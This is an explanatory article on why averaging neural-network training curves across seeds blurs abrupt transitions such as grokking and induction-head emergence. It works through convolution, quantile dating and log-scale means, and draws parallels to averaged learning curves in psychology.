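# Averaging training curves across random seeds when runs change abruptly at different steps

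## What is averaged when training is repeated with different seeds?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps until the output fits a set of examples. Several parts of this process are random, so researchers often train the same network several times and publish an average of the results. The average is a fair summary when the runs follow much the same path. In some settings, however, each run changes abruptly once, at a different step from the others. The averaged curve then looks gradual although every run changed suddenly, and a reader who uses it to infer when the change happened or what it correlates with can be badly mistaken.

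### Seeds, runs and the usual figure

A computer generates random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a single number, the seed. Each seed gives its own reproducible sequence of random numbers. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) lists weight initialization (the values the weights have before the first step), the shuffling of the training set and data augmentation (random alterations of the training examples) among the parts of training that depend on the seed. A run is one complete training of one model with one seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same architecture, data and settings, but they start from different weights and go through the examples in a different order.

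The seed does not fully determine a run's outcome. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of very small networks with about 12,000 parameters, reports outcomes so sensitive that rounding-level differences could change them. It recommends reporting the thread count and device along with results from many seeds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment that shows why runs should be repeated. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does, here for making a simulated two-legged figure run. The experimenters ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves differed so much that a standard test for a difference between groups gave a p-value of 0.0016. A reader could have mistaken them for the results of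 two algorithms of different quality. At the time, averages over fewer than five runs were not unusual in the field.

The usual figure reduces such a set of runs to one line. A training curve is a metric plotted against the training step: the loss, for instance, which measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers, or the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. If run i has the value xᵢ(t) at step t, and there are n runs, the pointwise mean is

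m(t) = (x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + xₙ(t)) / n.

The researcher draws a shaded band around this line. The band may show the standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs scatter, or the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs and measures the uncertainty of the mean. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* uses the standard error, usually over eight seeds. With eight runs, standard error bars are almost three times narrower than standard deviation bars.

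The pointwise mean is calculated separately at each step. The mean at step 3,000 uses every run's value at that step, without linking it to the same run's value at step 3,100. Shuffling the run names at every step would therefore leave the mean unchanged. Losing the link between a run's values hardly matters when all the curves rise slowly together, but it matters a great deal when the goal is to study jumps in individual runs.

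### Two abrupt changes

A transition is a change in a metric that takes up a small part of the run. Grokking is probably the best-known example. Ordinarily, a network's accuracy improves at about the same time on its training examples and on examples held out of training. In grokking, the network gets the training examples right early, but its held-out accuracy stays poor until it jumps much later. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cites Power and colleagues (2022) for the phenomenon, examines grokking in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training loss dropped to nearly zero while the held-out loss rose, and the held-out loss fell sharply only later. Across 40 seeds, some runs converged thousands of epochs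 (passes through the training data) before others.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) follows grokking runs further, into a phase where test accuracy falls again. The phases came in the same order with every seed examined, but the step at which the decline began varied modestly.

The other example comes from language models. A transformer contains attention heads, components that use information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to help predict the next one. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) measured this by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and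 computing how strongly a head attended from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed its earlier occurrence. This score changes abruptly during training. The measure is based on work by Olsson and colleagues (2022), who had already reported that induction heads emerge suddenly and early in training.

The transition time, T, is the step at which a run makes its transition, according to a stated rule. The transition width, w, is the number of steps the change takes within one run. The timing spread is how much T varies between runs, and σ is the standard deviation of T. The rule for T has to be stated because researchers date the same kind of curve differently. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) dates grokking to the first step at which test accuracy crosses 99%. Aoyama and colleagues fit a chain of straight segments to the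 attention score and take the first bend as the point of emergence. The two rules would give nearly the same step on a steep curve but could give very different steps on a shallow one.

In an invented example, ten runs differ only in their seed. In each run, accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 and loss falls from 1 to 0.01, both within about 100 steps. The jumps come at steps 2,000, 2,400, 2,700, 3,000, 3,300, 3,700, 4,200, 4,900, 6,000 and 8,800. The mean transition time is 4,100 steps and the median is 3,500. The timing spread σ is about 2,000 steps, or about 20 times the width w.

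Spreads measured in real experiments are often smaller relative to the mean than the roughly 50% in the invented example. For nine grokking runs with the same weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards zero), *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* reports a mean transition time of 3,398 steps and a standard deviation of 361, or about 11% of the mean. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a median ratio of 8% and a maximum of 18% across ten configurations of a grokking experiment, each run with five seeds. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found tight confidence intervals around the point of emergence in six configurations, though they used only three seeds for each, which is few for estimating a spread. Even a spread that is small relative to the mean can be large relative to the width of the jump.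 A spread of 361 steps would still be more than three times the width of the jumps in the invented example.

Some runs have no transition time. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), which used ten seeds for each setting of an image-like physics task, one seed persistently failed to grok. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found its largest spread close to the boundary where grokking stops happening, where chance could decide whether a network grokked within the budget of 150,000 steps. A run that ends before any transition is censored, meaning that its T is known only to exceed the length of the run. Leaving such runs out would make transition times look earlier and more uniform than they are.

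### Differences in height and differences in timing

Training curves from different seeds can have different values at the same stage of training, which statisticians call amplitude variation. They can also reach the same stage at different steps, which is called phase variation. Both terms belong to functional data analysis, the branch of statistics that treats whole curves as data.

Training runs with different seeds vary in how high their final test accuracy is on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% for one training configuration, with some seeds above 95% and pairs of seeds more than one percentage point apart. To test whether the higher-scoring seeds had produced better networks, the study split the test images in two, picked the best quarter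 of the runs on one half, and measured the accuracy of those runs on the other half. With longer training, they beat the average there by only 0.02%. Most of the variation in accuracy therefore came from which images happened to be in the test set. Averaging suits this kind of variation well because a single run could have an accuracy of 94.42%, and adding more runs makes the estimate of the average more precise.

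The error band can mislead even when it is used only to show differences in height. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) compares two orders of carrying out the training iterations. With one of them, each run was stable, but runs with different seeds followed widely separated paths. An average with error bars would have made the individual runs look more variable than they were, so the study plots each seed separately.

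When runs change abruptly at different steps, their mean accuracy at a given step can be far from the accuracy of every run. At step 3,500 of the invented example, five runs have finished their jump and have an accuracy of 1, while the other five have not started theirs and have an accuracy of 0, so the pointwise mean is 0.5. A run has an accuracy near 0.5 only in the middle of its own jump, which lasts about 100 steps. Adding more runs would estimate the mean more precisely, but the mean would still not describe any of them.

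Differences in height and timing are easiest to separate when the change is abrupt, because all runs share the same levels before and after it and differ only in the step at which it happens. They are harder to separate on a slowly improving curve, where a run that is behind in quality is also late. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied image-generating models using FID, a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones. In the largest model tested, the luckiest seed reached after 1 million steps the score that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. That gap can correctly be described as either a difference in score at a fixed step or a delay of a million steps.

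The amount of timing variation between seeds depends more on the training set-up than on the task. Hu and colleagues trained 40 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and found that learning was smooth and hardly affected by the seed. All 40 runs went through the same sequence of stages, in slightly different amounts of time. On modular addition, both the sequence of stages and the time taken varied widely between runs. But when the researchers removed batch normalization and residual connections, which are standard ways to stabilize the training of image networks, image classification also varied between seeds. Stabilizing training on modular addition reduced the variation. Training curves from a familiar task may therefore not be safe to average.

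### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists ran into this difficulty long before anyone trained large networks. They taught animals or people a task, recorded each learner's performance trial by trial, and averaged across the group to get a learning curve. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces the first warnings to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying the actual individual. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* (Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch, 2024) dates the start of the formal debate to the 1950s, with papers by Sidman (1952), Hayes (1953), Estes (1956) and others. The debate was about when a law that holds for each individual also holds for the group average. A linear law does, because the mean of several straight lines is a straight line with the average slope. But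 the mean of exponential curves with different rates is not exponential, so a researcher who fits a formula to the group curve may recover a law that no member of the group follows.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, recount Estes's warning that a given mean curve could have come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Hayes called group curves "quite irrelevant to basic problems of learning theory" and proposed aligning learners at the moment they reached a criterion, an early form of the alignment that researchers now apply to training runs. *Mathematical concept formation in children*, a paper in *American Psychologist*, describes the extreme case, an all-or-none model in which each child's curve is flat until the point of learning and then jumps. Because the children jump on different trials, the pooled data give the familiar incremental curve.

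Experiments on human learning show that an average curve can hide how individuals learn. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* compares a task that people could solve by finding a rule with one that they had to memorize item by item. The average curves were nearly identical, but individuals performed at chance for many trials in the rule task before suddenly solving it, and improved gradually in the memorization task. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn a list repeated during an experiment, points out that the field's belief in gradual learning rests on curves aggregated over participants.

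This analysis applies to training runs as well as to rats and children, because it requires only that each individual curve has a change and that the changes happen at different times. Individual curves are easier to measure for networks than for people. A person gives one answer per trial, so Smith and Ell had to score people in blocks of six trials. Erdfelder and colleagues note that pooling is the only option when there are very few responses per participant. A researcher can test a network on thousands of examples at any step, and so usually has a clean curve for each run before computing the mean.

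## Why does the average of sudden changes look gradual?

When every run jumps from 0 to 1, the mean at a given step is the share of runs that have already jumped. The mean rises a little each time another run jumps, so how long it takes to climb depends on how far apart the jumps are, and hardly at all on how fast each one is.

### The mean as a count of finished runs

Suppose that run i has an accuracy of 0 before step Tᵢ and an accuracy of 1 from then on. Adding up the accuracies of all runs at step t counts the runs whose transition time is t or earlier, and dividing by n turns the count into a fraction:

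m(t) = (number of runs with Tᵢ ≤ t) / n.

Statisticians call this fraction, as a function of t, the empirical cumulative distribution of T. As the number of runs grows, it approaches F(t), the probability that a run with a new seed will have made its transition by step t. The averaged accuracy curve therefore shows the cumulative distribution of transition times. If the metric jumps from a to b, the mean is a + (b − a)F(t). The mean loss in the invented example is 1 − 0.99F(t).

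For the ten runs of that example, the mean accuracy rises as follows.

| Step at which a run jumps | Mean accuracy after the jump | Steps since the previous jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1 | – |
| 2,400 | 0.2 | 400 |
| 2,700 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 300 |
| 3,300 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 3,700 | 0.6 | 400 |
| 4,200 | 0.7 | 500 |
| 4,900 | 0.8 | 700 |
| 6,000 | 0.9 | 1,100 |
| 8,800 | 1.0 | 2,800 |

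The mean reaches 0.1 at step 2,000 and 0.9 at step 6,000. It takes 4,000 steps to cover a range that each run crosses in about 100.

The right-hand column explains another false impression the mean can give. The mean climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 in 1,300 steps, takes 2,700 more to reach 0.9, and then another 2,800 to reach 1.0. The curve flattens because a few seeds changed late. A reader could mistake this for a network that learns most of the task quickly and then struggles with the hardest examples, but no run did this.

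The mean of only ten runs is a staircase, and a careful reader might notice the stairs. With 1,000 runs, each stair would be 0.001 high and the curve would look smooth. Adding seeds, the usual remedy for an unreliable average, makes this average look more gradual. Smoothing the plotted line has the same effect.

The distribution of T can even give the mean the shape that a theory of gradual learning predicts. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, points out such a case in research on conditioning, where an animal learns that a signal such as a tone announces food. Suppose that learning is all-or-none and that an animal which has not yet learned has the same small chance p of doing so on every trial. After t trials a fraction (1 − p)ᵗ of the animals has still not learned, so the group mean is

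1 − (1 − p)ᵗ ≈ 1 − e^(−pt).

Many standard theories of conditioning produce the same formula from a different assumption, that each trial strengthens the association between tone and food by a fixed fraction k of what remains to be learned. The strength, as a share of its maximum, then follows 1 − e^(−kt). If p equals k, the two curves coincide. Researchers therefore can't tell from the group mean, however precisely they measure it, whether every animal improves a little on every trial or each animal improves once, completely, at a random time.

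### When each transition takes time

Real transitions are not instantaneous. Let g be the shape of a single transition, rising from 0 to 1 around step zero, so that run i follows g(t − Tᵢ). If all runs share this shape and differ only in T, the mean over many runs is

m(t) = ∫ g(t − s) f(s) ds,

where f is the probability density of T. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. It amounts to placing a copy of the transition at every possible time, weighting each copy by the probability of that time, and adding them all up.

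The width of the result follows from looking at slopes. Because g rises by 1 in total, its slope is a bump with an area of 1, like a probability distribution, and w can stand for the standard deviation of that bump. The slope of the mean is this bump convolved with f. Convolving two distributions gives the distribution of the sum of two independent quantities, and the variances of independent quantities add. Hence

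width of the mean = √(w² + σ²).

With w = 100 and σ = 2,000, the width is about 2,002 steps, only two or three more than if each run changed instantly. (Strictly, a jump that takes 100 steps at a constant rate has a standard deviation of only 29 steps, but the difference has no practical effect here.) The width would be 2,000 steps with w = 10 and 2,236 with w = 1,000, so a hundredfold difference in how abruptly the runs change would widen the averaged curve by 12%.

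Smaller timing spreads also widen the transition in the mean curve. With w = 100 and the 361-step spread of the grokking runs described earlier, that transition would be 375 steps wide. The distortion is slight only when σ is small relative to w. When σ is half of w, the mean's transition is about 12% too wide.

In principle, a researcher could recover w by subtracting σ² from the squared width of the mean curve and taking the square root. But calculating σ requires the transition time of each run, and anyone who has the individual curves can measure w on them directly.

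The convolution formula holds only if the shape of the transition does not depend on T. If late runs also change more slowly, the mean has a somewhat different shape. The width formula still holds if T marks the centre of each transition and w² is replaced by its average over the runs.

The same effect arises wherever curves share a shape but not a position. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives an example with task difficulty on the horizontal axis instead of time. Five people of different ability make more errors as the problems get harder. Their error rates rise equally fast but from different starting points, so the average curve doesn't look like any of the five.

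*Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on cognitive modelling, simulates 100 learners over 120 trials each. Each learner performed at chance, 50% correct, until some trial, then improved in a straight line. The rate of improvement differed little between learners, but the starting trial had a standard deviation of 20. Among the learners plotted individually, one began improving almost at once and another only after 80 trials. The average rose in a smooth curve from the first trial, which no simulated learner did. It closely matched the average that Hayes published in 1953 for rats learning to tell a brighter from a darker stimulus. The match means that late, fast learners are enough to produce Hayes's curve, but it doesn't independently confirm that the rats learned this way, since the simulation was built to imitate them.

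The chapter also quotes Estes's rule that averaging preserves the form of a curve if each parameter in its formula either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the horizontal variable. Logarithmic curves, a log x, and quadratic curves meet this condition. A transition does not, because T is inside the function g(t − T) and shifts the whole curve sideways.

### Brief spikes nearly vanish

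If a metric jumps from 0 to 1 in each run and stays there, the mean over many runs still climbs from 0 to 1, but more slowly. Some metrics instead rise briefly and fall back, and the mean of many such spikes hardly rises.

Suppose that each run has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spike of height h and width w, centred on its transition time:

h · exp(−(t − T)² / 2w²).

The area under each spike is proportional to h times w. Averaging leaves the area unchanged, since every run contributes the same amount. If T also follows a Gaussian distribution, the mean is again bell-shaped, with a width of √(w² + σ²). A wider bump with the same area has to be lower, and its height is

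h · w / √(w² + σ²).

For w = 100 and σ = 2,000, this is about 5% of h. A spike that dominates the plot of every run would appear in the mean as a low bump thousands of steps wide.

That figure applies to a large number of runs. Averaging ten runs cannot reduce an isolated spike of height h below h/10, because the mean is at least h/10 at the step where one run peaks. If each of the ten runs in the invented example had such a spike, the mean would show ten small bumps, each about 0.1h high, which would be easy to dismiss as noise. Averaging ten runs reduces independent random noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but reduces an isolated spike by a factor of 10. The spike's height relative to the noise is therefore about three times smaller in the mean than in a single run. Averaging helps bring out a faint signal only if the signal occurs at the same step in every run.

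Averaging reduces the steepness of a jump by the same factor as the height of a spike, because the slope of a jump is itself a brief spike. If that slope is bell-shaped and 100 steps wide, the averaged curve at its steepest is about 5% as steep as the jump in a single run.

### What a gradual mean leaves open

A gradual mean can also come from runs that each improve gradually, so it isn't safe to assume that it conceals sudden changes. For example, ten other runs could all follow the averaged curve of the invented example exactly, reaching 0.1 at step 2,000, 0.5 at step 3,300 and 0.9 at step 6,000. Each run would improve over thousands of steps, and their mean would be the same as before.

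Many intermediate cases also produce the same mean. For example, replacing the two runs that jump at steps 2,000 and 2,400 with two runs that each rise by 0.5 at both steps leaves the sum of the two accuracies unchanged throughout training. Doing this for all five successive pairs gives ten runs that learn in two stages and have the same mean as before. The mean at each step determines only the sum of the ten accuracies, and many different sets of accuracies have that sum, so readers cannot infer the shape of any run from a gradual mean.

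A steep mean curve is more informative than a gradual one. If accuracy never decreases in any run, the squared width of the mean curve's rise equals σ² plus the average of w², where w is the width of a single run's rise and σ is the spread in when the runs rise. Neither term can exceed the total, so when mean accuracy rises within 100 steps, the runs must typically have risen that fast too, and at nearly the same time.

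Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions by fitting formulas to averaged curves. Psychologists long believed that skill improves with practice according to a power law, a smooth curve with smaller gains from each further session. As *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* recounts, Heathcote and colleagues (2000) examined individual learners and found that an exponential curve described them better. They attributed the power law's popularity to averaged data. Smith and Ell see a similar danger for models of how people learn categories. Many of these models learn by small adjustments and so suit a gradual group curve. Modellers may therefore be tempted to use such a curve even for a task where people learn by suddenly finding a rule.

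### Evidence from animals and people

Researchers cannot tell from the mean whether individuals change suddenly, so they have to examine each individual separately. Doing this for animals and people in several kinds of task has produced mixed results.

Smith and Ell first checked by simulation that sudden insight could produce an ordinary learning curve. They gave 50 hypothetical learners 100 blocks of six trials each. Every learner began with a probability of a correct answer near 0.5 and switched to a probability near 1.0 from one block to the next. They drew the block of the switch, T, from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 32. Averaged block by block, the learners appeared to improve continuously. The cumulative distribution of T predicts that the middle 80% of the rise takes about 82 blocks.

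The simulation shows that sudden learning could produce a gradual average, but not that real people learn suddenly. To examine that, Smith and Ell used two earlier experiments in which people sorted striped patterns or rectangles into categories by a simple rule. When they aligned the participants at the block where each one reached a criterion, accuracy rose from about 0.55 before that block to about 0.96 after it. Most of the increase came between two successive blocks.

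Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) made the best-known case for sudden change in animals. According to Harris, they surveyed data from a variety of conditioning experiments and analysed each animal separately. They used an algorithm to find bends in each animal's cumulative record, a running total of its responses. A bend marks a change in the response rate. They also fitted each animal's responses with a Weibull function, a curve that can rise slowly or almost in a step. Individual animals began responding more abruptly than one would expect from gradual learning, and Gallistel and colleagues argued that the familiar smooth curve was an artefact of averaging. In their view, an animal accumulates evidence that the signal predicts food and starts responding at full strength once the evidence passes a threshold.

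Papachristos and Gallistel (2006), in *Autoshaped Head Poking in the Mouse*, applied the same kind of analysis to mice that learned to poke their heads into an opening in anticipation of food. In most mice, the increases in head poking were abrupt. They also tended to occur between training sessions, which suggests that learning depended on sessions as well as on single trials.

The largest body of individual curves comes from Lumosity, a commercial programme of online brain-training games. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed the first 500 scores of every user who had completed one of four tasks at least 500 times, which gave 25,280 curves from 22,460 people. In two of the tasks, users compared each symbol with one shown earlier. In the third they had to ignore distracting birds around a central one, and in the fourth they produced words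 from a given beginning. In all four tasks, a single power law fitted the averaged curve almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variance that a formula accounts for) above 0.99.

The individual curves were less simple. Donner and Hardy fitted each one with up to ten power laws joined end to end, adding a piece only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Solutions with two or three pieces were the most common in every task. After a correction for measurement noise, the joined curves explained 90.74% of the variance, and a single power law explained 85.97%. The single law therefore fit even individual curves well, and the breaks accounted for about a third of the variance it left unexplained.

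Performance dropped immediately in 78% of the transitions, but in more than 80% of them the new curve overtook the old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy interpret this as people giving up a familiar strategy for one that works better in the long run. These dips are not visible in the averaged curves, as the formula for spikes predicts for brief events that happen at different times.

When Donner and Hardy tested the method on artificial curves made from a single power law, it wrongly split 17.9% of them into several pieces. It also missed the breaks in 22% of the artificial curves that had them. The 17.9% error rate is too low to explain why multiple pieces were the most common result, but a break in any one person's curve may not be real. People also improved smoothly between breaks, so the breaks were not all-or-none jumps. The first piece typically lasted about 125 exercises.

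Harris's own experiments give the clearest reason not to assume that a gradual average hides sudden jumps. He trained 23 rats with a light or sound that lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet. Each rat had 20 trials a day for 18 days, or 360 in all. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. The group average followed an exponential curve with an R² of 0.99, which a group of all-or-none learners could have produced.

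Harris then fitted a Weibull function to the responses of each of 22 rats, leaving out one that had almost stopped responding. On average, responding reached 10% of its final level at trial 24 and took another 129 trials, over six days of training, to reach 90%. Responding therefore rose fairly slowly after an initial delay. The delay was short compared with the length of the experiment, as 21 of the 22 rats had reached the 10% level by trial 40.

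In terms of the width formula, these rats are the reverse of the invented example, because nearly all of their starting points lay within 40 trials of one another, while the typical rise took more than three times as long. Most of the group curve's gradualness was therefore already present in the individual curves. The exceptions included one rat whose rise from 10% to 90% took only 7 trials and another whose rise took 357. A second experiment with 17 rats gave similar results. Responding took 114 trials to rise from 10% to 90% for a signal that always led to food, and 247 for a signal that led to food a third of the time.

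The fits leave room for doubt because a rat's behaviour varies greatly from trial to trial. The Weibull functions explained only about 30% of the variance in single-trial counts, and a small jump could go unnoticed in data this noisy. Noise can also make a gradual change look sudden. Harris found that an algorithm looking for the sharpest change in each record could find one in simulated data that rose gradually. He also cites supporting evidence from a detailed study by Kehoe and colleagues (2008), which found that as rabbits learned to close an inner eyelid, the size of each rabbit's response grew continuously.

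The two sets of animal data also differ on whether late learners resemble early ones, which matters for the convolution formula. Gallistel and colleagues found little or no correlation in pigeons between the delay before responding began and either the steepness of the rise or its final level. In Harris's first experiment, rats that started later reached a higher final level, with a correlation of 0.78. When late learners reach higher levels, they contribute more than their share to the group curve, so the mean no longer depends only on how many have learned.

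Even a gradual curve from a single run may be an average of sudden changes, because a run's accuracy is already an average over test examples. If each example switched from wrong to right at its own step and stayed right, the run's accuracy would be the cumulative distribution of those steps, just as the mean over runs is the cumulative distribution of T. The smooth curve would then describe the run's overall accuracy correctly, but not how the network came to get any particular example right. A researcher can check this by recording the result for each example at every test.

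## What date does an averaged curve give for the change?

Readers usually date a change by the step at which the averaged curve crosses a chosen level. In the invented example, that step ranges from 2,000 to 8,800 depending on the level, and no level gives the mean transition time of 4,100.

### Thresholds read quantiles

The mean accuracy at each step is the share of runs that have jumped, so the first step at which it reaches q is the q-quantile of T. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.5 gives step 3,300 and a threshold of 0.9 gives step 6,000. A few late runs pull the mean of T above the median, to step 4,100, where the mean curve is at 0.6.

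A rule that works well on single runs can give a misleading date for the mean curve. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) dates grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic to the first test at which held-out accuracy exceeded 95%. On any one of the invented runs, the dates from this rule and a 50% rule would differ by at most 100 steps. On the mean curve, the 50% rule gives step 3,300 and the 95% rule gives step 8,800, which is the date of the slowest run.

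With more seeds, the rise also appears to start earlier and end later, even though the training is the same. On average, the earliest of n runs changes at the 1/(n + 1) quantile of T, which is about 9% for ten runs and 1% for 100.

The same problem affects recordings of the brain's electrical responses, which researchers average over many trials. *ERPLAB*, a paper on software for analysing these recordings, notes that the averaged wave begins substantially earlier than single-trial waves do on average, because the timing varies between trials. It suggests that the point where the wave reaches 50% of its peak may be more representative. For training runs that jump from 0 to 1, the averaged curve reaches 50% at the median of T, which is a reasonable date for a typical run but differs from the mean of T when the distribution is lopsided.

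Averaging the curves and then finding where the mean crosses a threshold can give a different step from finding where each run crosses it and then averaging those steps. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimization algorithms, call each run's value at a fixed step a vertical cut, and the step at which each run reaches a fixed value a horizontal cut. They prefer horizontal cuts because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning, whereas the difficulty of halving an error depends on the problem. The pointwise mean averages vertical cuts, so the step at which it crosses a threshold is read from a curve that no run followed.

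Curves can also be averaged horizontally. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) plots the average time an algorithm needs to reach each target value. For the invented runs, this average would be about 4,100 steps for every target between 0 and 1, so the averaged curve would jump as abruptly as a single run does. This method requires the individual curves, and every run must reach the target.

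### The area above the curve

The mean of T can still be recovered from the averaged curve if every run is known to be a step from 0 to 1 and all of them have jumped. Before its jump, run i leaves a rectangle of height 1 and width Tᵢ between its curve and the top of the plot. Averaging the curves averages these areas, so if training ends at step S,

∫₀ˢ (1 − m(t)) dt = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n.

In the invented example, the area is 2,000 × 1 up to the first jump, then 400 × 0.9, 300 × 0.8, and so on down to 2,800 × 0.1, for a total of 4,100. For a metric that jumps from a to b, the average jump step is the area between the mean curve and the level b, divided by the size of the jump. If the jumps are gradual, this gives the average position of their centres.

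The rule fails if some runs have not jumped by step S, because the area is then only a lower bound on the mean of T. Relapses also distort the area, because each one adds to it long after the first transition. Hampton and colleagues followed 25 two-layer baseline runs for 50,000 epochs. All crossed 95%, but 22 later fell back to 95% or lower at least once.

When the assumptions hold, the curve shows the individual transition times as well as the mean of T. Each stair marks one transition time, so a reader could list all ten from a sufficiently precise plot, but couldn't tell which seed produced which time. That matters when two conditions share the same seeds. Hampton and colleagues compared the two-layer baseline with a modified network that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length. The mean first crossing came at epoch 18,368 in the baseline and at epoch 1,608 in the modified network.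 These two averages are enough to calculate the mean advantage of 16,760 epochs, but calculating its standard deviation, 5,307 epochs, requires matching each baseline run with the modified run that used the same seed.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports a more extreme case. Training 300 seeds with one processor thread and again with four changed only the rounding of the arithmetic. The number of runs that grokked rose from 74 to 81, a difference well within chance, but 49 seeds changed their outcome: 28 grokked only with four threads and 21 only with one. An average over the 300 runs would barely show these changes.

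### Arithmetic and geometric means on a logarithmic axis

Researchers often plot loss on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. In the invented example, loss falls from 1 to 0.01, so the midpoint of the fall on this axis is 0.1. The arithmetic mean doesn't pass 0.1 until the last of the ten runs jumps, at step 8,800. Just before that, nine runs have a loss of 0.01 and one still has a loss of 1, so the mean is (9 × 0.01 + 1) / 10 = 0.109.

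The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. After k of the ten runs have jumped from 1 to 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.01^(k/10), which reaches 0.1 at the fifth jump.

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Arithmetic mean loss | Geometric mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.631 |
| 3,300 | 5 | 0.505 | 0.100 |
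| 4,900 | 8 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| 6,000 | 9 | 0.109 | 0.016 |
| 8,800 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The choice of average moves the apparent date of the change from step 3,300 to step 8,800. It also changes the shape of the curve. On the logarithmic axis, the arithmetic mean falls slightly less than halfway over the first nine jumps and the rest of the way at the last one. A reader would see a sharp drop at step 8,800 and might take it for the moment when the network learned the task.

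The problem grows as the final loss gets smaller. If loss falls from 1 to b, the midpoint on the logarithmic axis is √b, and the arithmetic mean reaches it when the share of runs that have jumped is

q = 1 / (1 + √b).

This is 91% for b = 0.01 and 99% for b = 0.0001. The better the runs' final performance, the more the apparent date depends on the slowest runs.

*Acceleration by Random Stepsizes* (2024) describes a similar gap between the two averages for an optimization method that chooses its step sizes at random. Typical runs approach the solution quickly, but rare runs that diverge can make the arithmetic mean of the remaining distance grow. If each step multiplies the distance by 1/9 or 3 with equal probability, then after ten steps the arithmetic mean is about 83 times its starting value, while the geometric mean is 0.4% of its starting value.

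The geometric mean does not suit every metric. A single zero makes it zero, so the geometric mean accuracy of the invented runs would stay at 0 until step 8,800. The right average depends on the question, as *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) argues for computer benchmarks. To find the configuration with the shortest total runtime, a researcher needs a mean that preserves the total, even if the geometric mean would better describe the distribution of individual times. Likewise, the arithmetic mean of T is right for budgeting many runs, while the geometric mean of the loss is closer to a typical run on a logarithmic axis.

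Authors should state which average they used. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) retracts a headline result because a row labelled as a geometric mean contained arithmetic means. The values were perplexities (exponentials of the loss) averaged over four kinds of text, and correcting the error changed the baseline from 16.151 to 12.943. The same confusion can arise when averaging over seeds. The geometric mean of perplexity is the exponential of the arithmetic mean of the loss, so two papers that both report "the mean" could give different dates for the same runs if one averages perplexity and the other averages loss.

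### Mistaking a narrower spread for a sharper change

Two training conditions are also hard to compare by their averaged curves, because the transition times may be more spread out in one condition than in the other. Suppose a new setting moves every transition time in the invented example halfway towards the mean of 4,100. The jumps then come at steps 3,050, 3,250, 3,400, 3,550, 3,700, 3,900, 4,150, 4,500, 5,050 and 6,450, and each still takes 100 steps.

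| | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean curve first moves | 2,000 | 3,050 |
| Mean curve reaches 0.5 | 3,300 | 3,700 |
| Mean curve reaches 0.9 | 6,000 | 5,050 |
| Mean curve finishes | 8,800 | 6,450 |
| Mean transition time | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Width of each jump | 100 | 100 |

Under the new setting, no run became sharper, and the average step at which runs changed stayed the same. Yet the mean curve starts to rise later, finishes earlier and climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in half the time, which makes the setting appear to delay learning and then make it more sudden. A researcher would call the new setting 400 steps slower using the 50% level, but 950 steps faster using the 90% level.

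The measured spread in transition times differs between settings. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained small transformers on a task where the network at first does not use part of its input. The loss stays on a plateau until the network starts to use that part, then falls sharply. Sahasrabudhe dated each run's transition to the first step at which the loss fell below half the plateau's height. With 10,000 training examples, the mean transition time was 9,867 steps (standard deviation 3,838) at a learning rate of 0.005, and 8,533 steps (standard deviation 1,893) at a learning rate of 0.007.

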